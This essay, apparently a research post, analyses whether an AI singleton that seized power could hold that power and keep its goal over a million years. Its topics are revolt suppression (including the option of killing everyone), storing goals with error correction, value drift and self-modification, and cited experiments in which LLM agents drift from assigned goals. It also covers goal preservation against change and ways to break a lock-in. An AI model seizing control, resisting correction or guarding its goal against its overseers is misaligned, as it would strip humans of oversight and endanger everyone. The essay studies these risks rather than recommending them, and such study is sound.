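Human subjects could do little against an AI that no longer needed them. They could not win over its soldiers, strikes would not harm it, and constant surveillance would make it hard for them to organize. Some of the usual causes of unrest might therefore stop mattering. *The People's History of Collapse*, a post on the EA Forum, summarizes Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) as arguing that inequality makes societies fragile and that democratic participation makes them more resilient. A world ruled by an AI could be extremely unequal, and its people might have no say. But inequality probably endangers a state mostly because the state depends on the people it mistreats, or because rival elites can use their anger, so an AI that depended on nobody could be safe even if it were widely hated.

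A singleton would have to be very good at suppressing revolts, though. Suppose somebody made one serious attempt to overthrow it every ten years. To have an even chance of surviving a million years, it would have to keep each attempt's chance of success to about 7 in a million or less. That limit could be looser if the singleton learned from failed attempts or made new ones rarer. It could also remove the risk of human revolt by killing everyone, and then only other AI systems could rebel.

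### Fiscal strain

A state that can't pay its soldiers and officials is likely to lose them. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* summarizes structural-demographic theory, an influential explanation of state breakdown, as combining this kind of fiscal crisis with falling living standards and competition among too many members of the elite. Proponents think these pressures build up together in agrarian societies over two to three centuries.

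The simulation of agrarian states uses a version of this theory. Small states that started with low populations would all collapse after around 500 years, once there were too many elites for the available positions. The states that formed afterwards lasted only about 200 years, because they began with larger populations and had less room to grow.

An AI singleton would have no nobles competing for offices and no army demanding wages. It could own the factories and power stations itself, so it would not need to collect taxes. It would still have to budget its resources, because computers wear out and every copy uses energy. It could also recreate the problem of too many elites by making many copies that each wanted resources for their own purposes. This seems much easier to prevent than human population growth, because the singleton could limit the number of copies as long as they obeyed it.

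### Distorted information

Rulers who frighten their subordinates tend not to hear bad news. Caplan's chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) gives the examples of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler, who ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames these errors partly on concentrated power, which let one man's peculiarities decide the fates of millions. Fear made the errors worse, because pointing out a coming disaster looked like disloyalty.

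An AI would probably have less trouble with subordinates who hide bad news out of fear. It could read sensors and records directly instead of relying on officials, and it could build subordinates that had no careers to protect. But a subordinate whose survival or influence depended on pleasing its superior could still learn to hide bad news. Power would also remain extremely concentrated, since nobody outside the AI could overrule it when it was wrong.

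Caplan adds that totalitarian methods have been very effective at goals that need only brute force or large amounts of resources. If keeping power mostly takes surveillance and force, an AI might do it well while making terrible mistakes elsewhere, though one of those mistakes might eventually destroy it.

### New technology

New technologies can change which values and groups succeed. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured more hierarchical societies. The printing press helped Protestantism spread. A regime that had perfected its control over one kind of society might later have to rule a different kind.

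Finnveden and colleagues give two reasons to think this cause would eventually disappear. At technological maturity, all the major technologies would already exist, so no new ones could cause upheaval. They also consider it implausible that an earlier invention could give a powerless group enough of an advantage to defeat a dominant coalition with as many loyal AI systems as it wants.

The second reason is plausible for a group of ordinary humans under surveillance, who could hardly develop an important technology in secret. It is less convincing for the AI systems that do the research, because they would see each discovery first. One of them might find a weapon, or a way to take over other AI systems, that a small group could use. A cautious singleton could forbid dangerous research, but it would then reach technological maturity later or never.

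The speed of AI could also make the early period more dangerous than the history of human states suggests. Finnveden and colleagues point out that social processes and technological progress cause most wars and major shifts of power, and that faster thinking would accelerate both. If an AI society ran 50 times faster than a human one, the speed imagined in *AI 2027*, and had the same risk of collapse per year of its own experience as Ciliberti's empires, it would last about six calendar years on average. This is an extreme case, because earthquakes would not come any faster and a factory might take nearly as long to build. But at that speed, a million calendar years of internal conflicts could be as demanding as 50 million years of human politics.

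### Hanson's argument that world government may rot

The economist Robin Hanson suggests that uniting the world under one government could itself cause decline. His *Will World Government Rot?* distinguishes systems that keep improving from systems that decay. Life on Earth as a whole accumulates innovations, but individual organisms age and die. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, while those with only a few firms innovate much less. Hanson worries that global governance might resemble the single organism or the concentrated industry.

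Software is Hanson's most detailed example. Programmers change a large program to add features or to suit new hardware and customers. The changes are haphazard, so parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, and each further change takes more work. Programmers can restructure the program to make it flexible again for a while, but somebody almost always eventually replaces it with a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems also become more complicated and harder to change. The Roman emperor Justinian had his legal code simplified, and Napoleon later adapted it and spread it across Europe.

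The main problem with applying these analogies to an AI singleton is that decaying systems usually end because something else replaces them. A company abandons its old software when a new program would serve it better. By Hanson's own account, older firms grow more slowly, but their death rate does not seem to depend on age. A singleton would have no competitor to take its place, so decay could make it slow, wasteful and bad at solving problems without shortening its rule much.

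Organisms are a better analogy for collapse, since they can die of old age without any rival. A decaying singleton could likewise fail if it became unable to do something essential, such as maintaining its power supply or responding to a new kind of disaster. Scheffer and colleagues' paper, which Hanson later added as evidence that ancient states decayed, only partly supports him. They found that the risk of collapse levelled off after two centuries, whereas it should probably have continued to rise if decay kept accumulating. Individual states may have kept decaying while the sturdier ones made the average look steady, but the data do not establish this.

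A singleton could also try to get the benefits of competition without rivals. It could have several teams of AI systems design replacements for its software, test them separately, and adopt the best. It could rewrite its systems from scratch every few centuries, before they became too tangled to change. Hanson notes that governments often use competition at smaller scales, and asks whether such competition would be enough to keep global governance simple and modular. An AI that enforced only a few rules, like the almost undetectable one that Bostrom describes, would have much less to maintain than one that ran the whole economy.

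This seems to be the best reply to Hanson, but the singleton would decide what counted as winning, and nothing outside it would show whether it had chosen the wrong test. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson worries that more capable government would reduce competition and let cultures drift further into dysfunction. He still expects the long-run result to be highly adaptive, because some places would use their new powers well and others badly. A singleton would lose that safeguard, since a bad choice at the top could apply everywhere at once.

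## Storing a goal without loss

An AI singleton can pursue the same goal for a million years only if some record of that goal lasts as long. The claim that a record can last that long is the best-supported premise of the argument for lock-in. Engineers can already keep digital information intact on hardware that regularly fails, and the resources needed grow very slowly with the length of storage. However, the calculations behind this claim assume that the copies do not all fail at once.

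### What there would be to store

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing whole minds instead of texts, and considers two kinds. The first is a whole-brain emulation, a human brain reproduced in software. It would preserve human goals in great detail, but people partly want things for themselves, so copies of one person might come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. The second is an AI built for this purpose. It could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length, and keep enough data about them to predict later what they would have thought.

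An AI that had seized power might find it easier to store its goal without loss than human founders would, because an exact copy of its own file would include the goal, even if the AI could not describe it. The AI would also have to preserve the designs of its computers, because the file is useless without a machine that can run it.

### Majority vote and repair

Digital storage has an advantage over a painting or a spoken tradition because each bit has only two allowed values. A machine can restore a slightly weakened 1 to a full 1, whereas small changes to a painting add up. A bit is corrupted only when the damage is large enough to flip it to the other value.

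The simplest way to protect a stored goal from corruption is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose each stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping each year, far more than in real hardware. Once a year, a machine compares the copies and resets any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two have flipped in the same year. If p is the chance that one copy flips, the chance of this is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 3 in 10,000.

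| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong after one year | Wrong bits per year in a trillion-bit file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 billion |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million |
| 11 | 4 in 10 billion | 440 |
| 35 | 4 in 10²⁷ | almost certainly none |

With 35 copies, the chance that even one of a trillion bits goes wrong in a trillion years is about 0.4%. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly 25 times less likely, so the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the storage time. The file would need 27 copies to last a million years with a similar level of safety, just eight fewer than for a trillion years.

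The yearly repair matters as much as the number of copies. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (John von Neumann, 1952) showed that the accuracy of an uncorrected memory decays toward that of a coin toss. If the memory errs with probability p at each step, its advantage over guessing is multiplied by 1 − 2p. At an error rate of 1% per year, an unrepaired bit has a 43% chance of being wrong after a century. A majority vote among 35 such copies would give the wrong answer about one time in five.

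Repair can also make an error permanent. If most copies of a bit flip in the same year, the machine will overwrite the remaining good copies with the wrong value, and later comparisons won't reveal the error. The calculation above counts this as a failure.

Storing thirty-five copies is a wasteful way to get this reliability. Error-correcting codes instead add check bits that each depend on many data bits, so a decoder can work out which bits have changed. Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem shows that, for a long enough message and under certain assumptions about independence, some code makes the chance of error as small as anyone likes while increasing storage by only a constant factor. If 1% of bits flip between repairs, that factor can in principle be as low as about 1.09, or 9% extra storage. The theorem does not provide a way to build such a code, but according to Forethought the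 best codes in use today come close to this limit.

### Reliable computers from unreliable parts

The copies need machinery to compare and repair them, and that machinery can also fail. Its errors could accumulate over many operations, even if the stored data had no errors at the start.

Von Neumann's answer was to apply majority voting inside the computer. Suppose a component takes three inputs that should agree and outputs the majority value. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the component itself malfunctions with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

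ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If each voting component has a 1% chance of error, repeated voting brings the signal's error rate to just over 1% and holds it there, however many steps follow. If that chance is one-sixth or more, the votes add more errors than they remove, and the signal eventually becomes no more reliable than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's first complete design was impractical because it roughly tripled the number of parts for each step in the calculation, so a calculation of 160 steps would have needed about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts. He then proposed replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. After each operation, extra components push the bundle back toward fully active or fully inactive. He estimated that this would work if each basic part failed less than about 1.07% of the time. With parts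 that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 20,000 in fewer than one in a billion billion.

He considered such bundles impractical with the technology of 1952. But he guessed, without proving it, that the number of wires needed to remember one bit grows only with the logarithm of how long the bit must last. By his rough constant, a bit refreshed a million times a second would need about 18,000 wires to have a 99% chance of lasting a year, and about 32,000 to have the same chance of lasting a trillion years.

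The same logarithm appears in the number of operations that reliable computing requires. A calculation with w operations has w chances to go wrong, so each operation must become more reliable as w grows. Reliability improves exponentially with added hardware, so each operation needs only about log w times as much hardware. The whole calculation then takes on the order of w log w operations instead of w. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits von Neumann with the argument for this overhead and Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making it rigorous.

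Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) thought there was a mistake in Dobrushin and Ortyukov's proof that some calculations require the logarithmic factor. They replaced the doubtful step and showed that the factor is necessary for computing parity, which is whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even. However, Pippenger had already shown in *On Networks of Noisy Gates* (1985) that "almost all" functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs need only a constant factor more parts. It seems a singleton could supply the extra parts in either case, since the base-2 logarithm of w is only about 80 even when w is a trillion trillion.

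These results also cover memories whose repair circuits are unreliable. *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) reports a proof that a memory built entirely from unreliable components can store information reliably. *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays* (Gacs 1989) explains that information decays during computation wherever a machine stores it, so the machine must actively maintain it. Gacs's model covers temporary faults, and he expected many of the same techniques to work for permanent ones. A singleton would still have to replace worn-out parts and supply energy for every round of correction.

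### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* on the EA Forum asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (about 8 million billion bits) for a billion years with less than a 1% chance of error.

Finnveden used an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day. At that rate, a single unprotected bit would have only a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years unchanged. He assumed that a machine would store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. With three copies, the petabyte would still pick up something like a million errors over that time, but with five it would have about a 99.99% chance of having none.

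He then accounted for larger accidents, such as an earthquake that smashes a hard drive. Suppose that five sites each hold the whole protected file, that each site has a 0.1% chance of losing it each day, and that someone replaces a lost file within a day. The chance that at least one site has the file at all times over a billion years is then about 99.96%. Storing five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes in all.

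The reader replied that using 96% of storage for redundancy might be a serious disadvantage against competitors, and that even a singleton might accept some risk of drift in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit a civilization used would take a lot of resources, but said that protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers, would take few. He also thought a singleton would usually be willing to use the extra storage, because it would be very rich and most of the resources it cared about would lie in the future. The exception would be a singleton that valued the present much more than the future or did not mind the most likely kinds of drift.

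This reply seems right about cost, but Finnveden's scheme depends heavily on maintenance. He noted that error correction would not save a hard drive left untouched for a billion years, because the whole drive would lose its magnetism. The scheme needs a working civilization to supply electricity and new hardware, so it cannot by itself show that the civilization will last.

### When all the copies fail together

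All these calculations multiply small probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. If each of n copies has a chance q of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is qⁿ. Now add an event that destroys every copy at once and has an annual chance c. The total chance of losing everything becomes

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

Adding copies reduces the second term but doesn't change c. Because c is a constant hazard rate, a value of one in a million per year gives a 63% chance of losing every copy within a million years, whether there are three copies or three billion.

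Finnveden's result is just as sensitive. If some event had a one in a billion chance per year of destroying all five sites, the file's chance of lasting a billion years would drop from 99.96% to about 37%. A sixth site would help only if that event could not reach it.

Redundancy can work even if faults are not strictly independent. Von Neumann assumed independence in his calculations, but he also described a looser assumption that he considered much more realistic. Under it, faults can depend on one another and on the state of the machine, as long as no situation raises a part's chance of failure above a fixed limit. A disaster that reaches every copy violates even this looser assumption, because it makes failure nearly certain in all of them at once.

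If copies are spread across the world, many disasters that would have destroyed all of them will destroy only some. Forethought adds that large accidents are usually easy to notice, so the institution can replace a damaged site before it loses another. The institution could also spread out its AI systems, factories and spare parts, so that any surviving region could rebuild the rest. Only a global catastrophe or intelligent action could then destroy everything.

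Natural catastrophes of that size are rare. The largest asteroid to hit Earth in the last 100 million years did most of its worldwide damage through the atmosphere, and data centres with nuclear power could probably survive that. A much larger object could melt the planet's surface, leaving only copies elsewhere in space. Copies that are farther apart share fewer dangers but take longer to compare and repair.

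Distance does much less to stop a single fault from corrupting every copy. A repair system has to be able to change every copy, so a faulty update or a saboteur in control of the system could write the same wrong version everywhere. The singleton could keep some copies offline, but it would then have to check them less often or reconnect them from time to time, which exposes them again. It could also use several repair systems with different designs, though even these sometimes fail together. The storage calculations don't estimate how likely such failures are, and over a million years they could easily matter more than random bit flips.

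### Intact bits and changed goals

Formation Research, a group concerned with lock-in risks, accepts the argument about storage and says nobody has explicitly developed it since *AGI and Lock-in*. It concludes that a digital ruler could keep its control "in its exact state without error in perpetuity". That claim is too strong, because error correction can preserve the ruler's software without preserving its army, its power supply or the loyalty of its deputies.

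The group also suggests ways to break an unwanted lock-in, such as adding random noise to the AI's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or forcing it to restart regularly. Adding noise to a few copies would not work for long if the other copies could outvote them. Restarting might help the AI, since Forethought recommends regular resets to stop goals from drifting. A restart would weaken the AI's rule only if somebody could use the interruption to act against it.

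Error correction also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones if the computer made them correctly. Suppose an AI studies a new philosophical argument, and what it learns slightly changes its goal. The learning process produced every bit of the new goal correctly, so the repair system will copy it to every site and protect it for the next billion years. Keeping the original in a separate archive would prevent its loss, but the AI would still have to consult the archive and agree to be bound by it. Even if the archived goal never changes by a single bit, the AI may come to understand its words differently and so act differently.

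## Keeping the same goal while learning

Value drift is a change in the goals a system acts on that its earlier self would not have endorsed. Error correction can't prevent it when the cause is learning, and an AI that rules for a million years has to keep learning. It must find out what is happening, handle situations nobody planned for, and drop habits that stop working.

Ordinary record-keeping might be enough to change an AI singleton's goals. An AI agent (a program that works through a long task by itself) can't keep everything it has read in view, so it often summarizes its records and later summarizes the summaries. "The owner slightly prefers tea" might become "the owner prefers tea" and then "serve only tea", even if every version is stored without error. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this semantic drift and attributes it mainly to repeated summarizing. *Always-On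 Agents* (2026), a survey, lists several ways agents get worse over time although their underlying model never changes, including compression, interference between memories, and revision. Most of that evidence is about performance, but a singleton that worked out its goals from its own notes would have the same weakness.

### Where the goal is kept

A route planner has a map and an instruction to minimize travel time. A better map changes the routes the planner picks but not the instruction. If an AI's goal were separate from the rest of its mind in this way, the AI could learn a great deal without changing its goal, and protecting the goal would mostly mean protecting one file.

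Human values don't seem to work like this. Forethought describes them as spread over many heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. They change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. An AI might not share all of these causes of change. If it explicitly pursued something very close to what its training rewarded, training would have put little pressure on that goal to change with circumstances, though the AI would still encounter new facts and arguments.

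Today's language models are more like humans than like the route planner, because the same weights produce a model's knowledge, skills and tendencies. Changing the weights to teach the model a fact may therefore also alter a tendency. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, points out that editing an agent's written description of itself changes an instruction, whereas editing its weights changes whatever interprets the instruction.

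Models may soon edit their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights studied its own graded answers, edited the weights it thought caused its mistakes, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on new problems. An accuracy score can't show whether the edit changed anything else, such as the model's goals.

### When the concepts in a goal dissolve

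A separate goal file doesn't solve the whole problem, because the file has to refer to things in the world. If the agent adopts a better model of what exists (its ontology), its goal may have no clear meaning in the new model. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*.

His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. It might define temperature by how energetically the atoms move. Suppose it then switches to quantum physics, where atoms have no exact position and speed and are not fundamental. Its new model may not include atoms at all. The agent's stored goal is unchanged, but the agent can no longer use it to rank states of the world.

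The agent could choose a new definition of temperature, but there is more than one candidate. It could keep using the average energy of motion, now calculated from quantum states, or it could use how much the disorder of a system grows when the system gains a little energy. The two definitions give nearly the same temperature for the air in a room but different temperatures for very cold objects, because quantum particles keep some energy of motion even at absolute zero. The original goal never required a choice between these definitions, so the agent can't decide which to use by rereading it.

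De Blanc's partial solution is to translate each state of the new model into the states of the old one that it most resembles, then apply the old goal. With a good translation, the agent can work out either model's predictions from the other. He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it believes has four places, and then discovers that it has five. The last two columns below apply his translation to that goal and to the goal of standing in the third place.

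| Place in the new model | Closest match in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal survives, as most people would expect. The second becomes a goal of standing in the fourth place, with half credit for the middle. It isn't obvious that the agent wanted this, since it might have cared about being third from the left or about being next to the end. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it takes too much computing for large models. His search also found several different translations that small changes could not improve, and he kept the best of ten attempts.

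An agent could avoid the crisis by having a goal about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, since those stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a stand-in for what the designers care about, and the agent may try to manipulate it. Such a goal might still be quite stable for a singleton that came to power against human wishes. Goals about people seem less stable. An AI that had to protect humans would need to decide whether a brain emulation counts as human, a question its founders might never have considered.

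### Why an agent would guard its goal

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most goal-directed systems would try to keep their goals as they are. An agent judges every option by its current goals, including the option of changing them. For example, an agent that loves books would consider it terrible to destroy them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent any change that would make it enjoy burning them.

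He allowed for exceptions. A goal can refer to itself, so that an agent satisfies it only by changing it. An agent with few resources might need a large part of them to store its goal. An agent facing opponents might also want to become one that carries out its threats, so that its opponents believe them.

This argument seems right about deliberate changes, and it gives a singleton a motive to devote a lot of resources to protecting its goal. It doesn't show that the singleton would succeed. An agent can refuse a change only if it can tell that the change affects its goals, and drift through learning may consist of thousands of small updates that each look like an improvement in knowledge. After the drift, the same argument gives the agent a reason to keep its new goal from being changed back.

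### Proving that a successor can be trusted

A singleton that improves itself has to judge whether its next version will share its goal. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal better. A theorem in logic makes this rule hard to apply to a whole line of successors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent can approve a successor built on the same principles, which can approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove from its axioms, T, that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check every future action in advance, especially if the successor will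 be smarter, so it has to reason in general terms that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe, and that any action proved safe from T is in fact safe.

The last step requires T to prove, for each relevant statement φ, that "if T proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about φ only if T already proves φ. If T could prove it about every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1, then T would prove them all and be useless. The AI therefore can't give this general approval to a successor with the same axioms.

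An AI can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. But after a hundred replacements the successor uses T₀, and the line of successors has to stop.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described some partial ways around this. One, by Benja Fallenstein, replaces the falling level with a number that the axioms leave unspecified. Every successor can then use the same axioms, but each agent can prove only weaker statements about the future. Later work gave up certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) presents a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that, in the long run, mostly trusts its own later probabilities. The method would take an impractical amount of computing, its guarantees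 hold only in the limit, and it deals with beliefs, so it doesn't yet give a way to build an agent that keeps its goal.

The singleton also may not need proof that each new version of itself will keep the same goal. It could test each version and accept a small risk, but the risk would have to be very small. If it replaced itself once a century for a million years, it would go through 10,000 replacements. To have an even chance of avoiding an unnoticed and ruinous change, it would need to keep the risk of one to about 7 in 100,000 per replacement.

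Existing systems are far from this. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) notes that self-improving agents now accept a rewrite because the model judges it useful or because one overall score goes up. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, shows that this judgement can be poor. He let six models write, test and revise their own standing instructions. Five of them then each did a blind comparison of answers they had given before and after a sample of their own changes.

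In 20 comparisons, GPT-4o never reliably preferred either version. GPT-5.1's changes made its answers worse 8 times out of 18 and better 3 times. Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 7 improvements in 10, though most of those came from writing the first instructions. Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the edit "a genuine step forward". These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at judging their own changes, but the experiment illustrates how a system can revise itself many times without being able to tell reliably what the revisions do.

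### Drift in current agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether agents keep to a goal during long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The researchers instructed each agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails from colleagues that favored the other goal but contained no orders to adopt it. They ran each test 20 times with different random settings.

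The drift score measured how far the share of the budget invested in stocks serving the assigned goal fell compared with a run without pressure, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (the maximum). The models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the instructions simply stated a goal of making profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Firmer instructions reduced drift a lot. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. The researchers found evidence that agents increasingly copied patterns in their own record as it grew longer.

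Newer models drift much less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. All but the older GPT-4o-mini showed essentially no drift over the 30 quarters. This is good evidence that the large drift in the earlier experiment was not a fixed property of language models.

These tests are very little evidence about whether an agent would keep its goal for a million years. Ten runs of 30 steps give 300 steps per model. If a model never fails in those steps, its chance of drifting could still be as high as about 1% per step, and an agent with that risk would have an even chance of drifting within about 17 simulated years. The agents also didn't learn the way a ruler would have to, because their weights stayed the same. And some of what looks like drift in these tests may be confusion about whom to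 obey. When Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message, several models often followed the user. A singleton would have no employer or customers, so it would not face that conflict.

Ordinary work can also shift what an agent says it believes, even when nobody tries to persuade it of anything. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarized a technical document. In some sessions the work was accepted quickly, while in others a manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. Models whose work was repeatedly rejected afterwards expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the social system, by roughly 2% to 5% of the scale. Unequal pay and a rude manager made no large difference. The models may have been playing the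 part of an overworked employee, and some showed signs of knowing they were in a study.

### Restored originals and resets

Forethought proposes that an institution could keep its goal even if its individual AI systems sometimes drift. When a difficult or important question came up, it would start a fresh copy of the original AI, explain the situation, and ask for a ruling. This copy would have had no chance to drift. The institution would also often reset its working systems to a thoroughly tested state. Where a job required long experience, copies that had learned less would supervise the experienced system. They might not understand everything it did, but they could stop it from doing anything catastrophic.

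A central group of restored originals could interpret the goal, while all the other systems tried to follow its rulings. Forethought thinks this would be better for a complicated goal than having each system keep its own understanding, since separate understandings might diverge and lead to conflict. But a mistake by the central group would affect every system, so the institution might be safer with several interpreters that settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling.

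The main difficulty is that a copy of the original has to learn about the present before it can judge it. After 100,000 years, it could have a great deal to learn, and learning would make it less like the original. Somebody also has to choose what to tell it, and the obvious candidates are the systems that may have drifted.

In the closest experiment, also by Menon and colleagues, a new model took over the investment fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The new model had the correct goal in its instructions and the full record of its predecessor's decisions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift and made it worse, although both had kept to the goal when they started from scratch. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the assigned goal. In a variant, the earlier agent was supposed to change goals partway through and then drifted. Most of the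 models that took over recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the wrong stocks they had inherited. A singleton would probably do better to give its restored original the facts of a case without the history of how others had handled similar ones.

An incomplete reset may leave much of the drift in place. Tallam gave a small model a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let the model save memories of users who liked speed. He then restored the careful description but kept the memories. Another model rated how strongly the answers showed the decisive style. The rating rose from 2.0 to 7.0 after the change and fell only to 5.4 after the restoration, so about two-thirds of the shift remained. The test used only five tasks and one family of models. It isn't evidence against a complete reset,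 since clearing the memories too would have recreated the original condition.

After a complete reset, however, an agent has to learn its job again, so developers let agents leave notes for their successors. In a smaller follow-up to the overwork experiment, agents wrote such notes, and new agents read them before doing the easy version of the job. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but on average those from overworked agents shifted the readers' attitudes too. A reset would therefore also need to clear or check the notes, and a checker might see nothing wrong with them.

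### What voting can and can't remove

A singleton could ask many copies of itself the same question and follow the majority answer. This protects against random drift for the same reason it protects against random bit errors. If each of 11 copies independently has a 10% chance of having drifted in a way that changes its answer, the chance that at least six are wrong is about 3 in 10,000.

As with stored copies, extra voters don't help against a cause that affects all of them, such as an argument that misleads every copy in the same way. Copies of one AI are especially likely to share mistakes because they have the same mind and may have read the same things. In the overwork experiment, repetitive work moved the models' average answers in a common direction, so a vote among thousands of overworked agents would still reflect the shift. The singleton would have to consult copies that had not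 done the work.

This is why Forethought suggests giving each restored copy a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order. The copies could advise on how to inform further copies and then discuss the case together. If their rulings depended on which argument they heard first, the singleton would know that something irrelevant was affecting them. But if an argument misled the copies regardless of the order, they would all agree, and their agreement would wrongly seem like a reason for confidence.

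### Drift or reflection

Some changes of mind are improvements, and an AI that blocked all of them could not apply its goal sensibly to a changing world. Forethought gives three signs that a change is drift. One is that the new judgement plainly contradicts a clear statement of the original goal. Another is that a less informed copy of the AI, after hearing a short and accurate summary, is confident that the informed copy has broken a rule it never wanted broken. The third is that the judgement depends on something the AI itself considers irrelevant, such as the order of the arguments.

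The second test could reject good reasoning. For example, an AI that must prevent suffering might start out believing that fish feel nothing. Centuries later, it might have strong evidence that they do, and spend a tenth of its resources on them. A copy with the old belief might hear a brief summary of this and conclude that its successor had gone mad. The copy might agree with its successor if it saw all the evidence, but then it would no longer be the less informed copy that the test requires.

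The definition of drift has the same problem. It depends on what the earlier self would endorse, which may depend on how much we imagine it has learned. If it has learned nothing, almost any surprising conclusion counts as drift, but if it has learned everything the later self has, the learning may have changed its goal too, and it will endorse whatever the later self does. I can't see a neutral amount of learning between these extremes, so an institution would have to choose an amount, and its choice would partly determine which values it ended up with.

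Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, gave coding agents short statements of values and let some of them rewrite the statements while working on a programming contest problem. Most of the revised values became highly specific to the task, and the statements tended to grow to several times their original length. Agents that started with cautious values scored better after revising them, while those that started with adventurous values scored worse. An outsider can use the contest score to judge which revisions helped, but a singleton revising its final goal would have no such separate measure, because it would judge results by the goal itself.

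Forethought doesn't rule out that reflection would lead all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough to behave very similarly. This could happen if there are moral facts that careful thinkers eventually discover. It could also happen if agents across a very large universe have reason to cooperate with others who think as they do, even without contact, and so to act on a compromise between all their values. An AI singleton that reflected freely would then lose its original goal, but it might keep its power, and the goal it ended up with could be extremely stable.

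It is hard to know how likely this is. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis counts against the first route, since an AI could presumably learn a moral fact and not care about it. Stroganov's models are probably only weak evidence of convergence. All six wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their instructions, and these values persisted even in a run with more than 100 revisions, but their makers had trained them all on human writing to be helpful assistants, so they probably began with these values. The study also measured only what the models wrote, and some other things they wrote were much less stable. When told to make itself happier, GPT-4o dropped all mention of being an AI by the tenth revision.

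### The price of forbidding new ideas

A singleton that could not tell drift from reflection might decide to avoid both. It could use simple AI systems to recognize troublesome arguments and keep them away from its decision-makers. When a case could not be settled without such an argument, it could choose an option that was imperfect but clearly not disastrous. It could also stop all philosophy, and if necessary stop inventing things, so that it would never meet a situation its original goal did not cover. Forethought points out that even incoherent values could last under these conditions, because nobody would discover the incoherence.

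An order that stopped inventing could last millions of years, but stagnation could eventually trap it on Earth. Forethought cites estimates that plants and animals will die out in 1 to 2 billion years as the Sun changes, and that the Sun will consume the planet in 7 to 8 billion. Such an order would also be poorly prepared for anything unexpected, much as Japan was when foreign warships arrived after it had largely given up guns.

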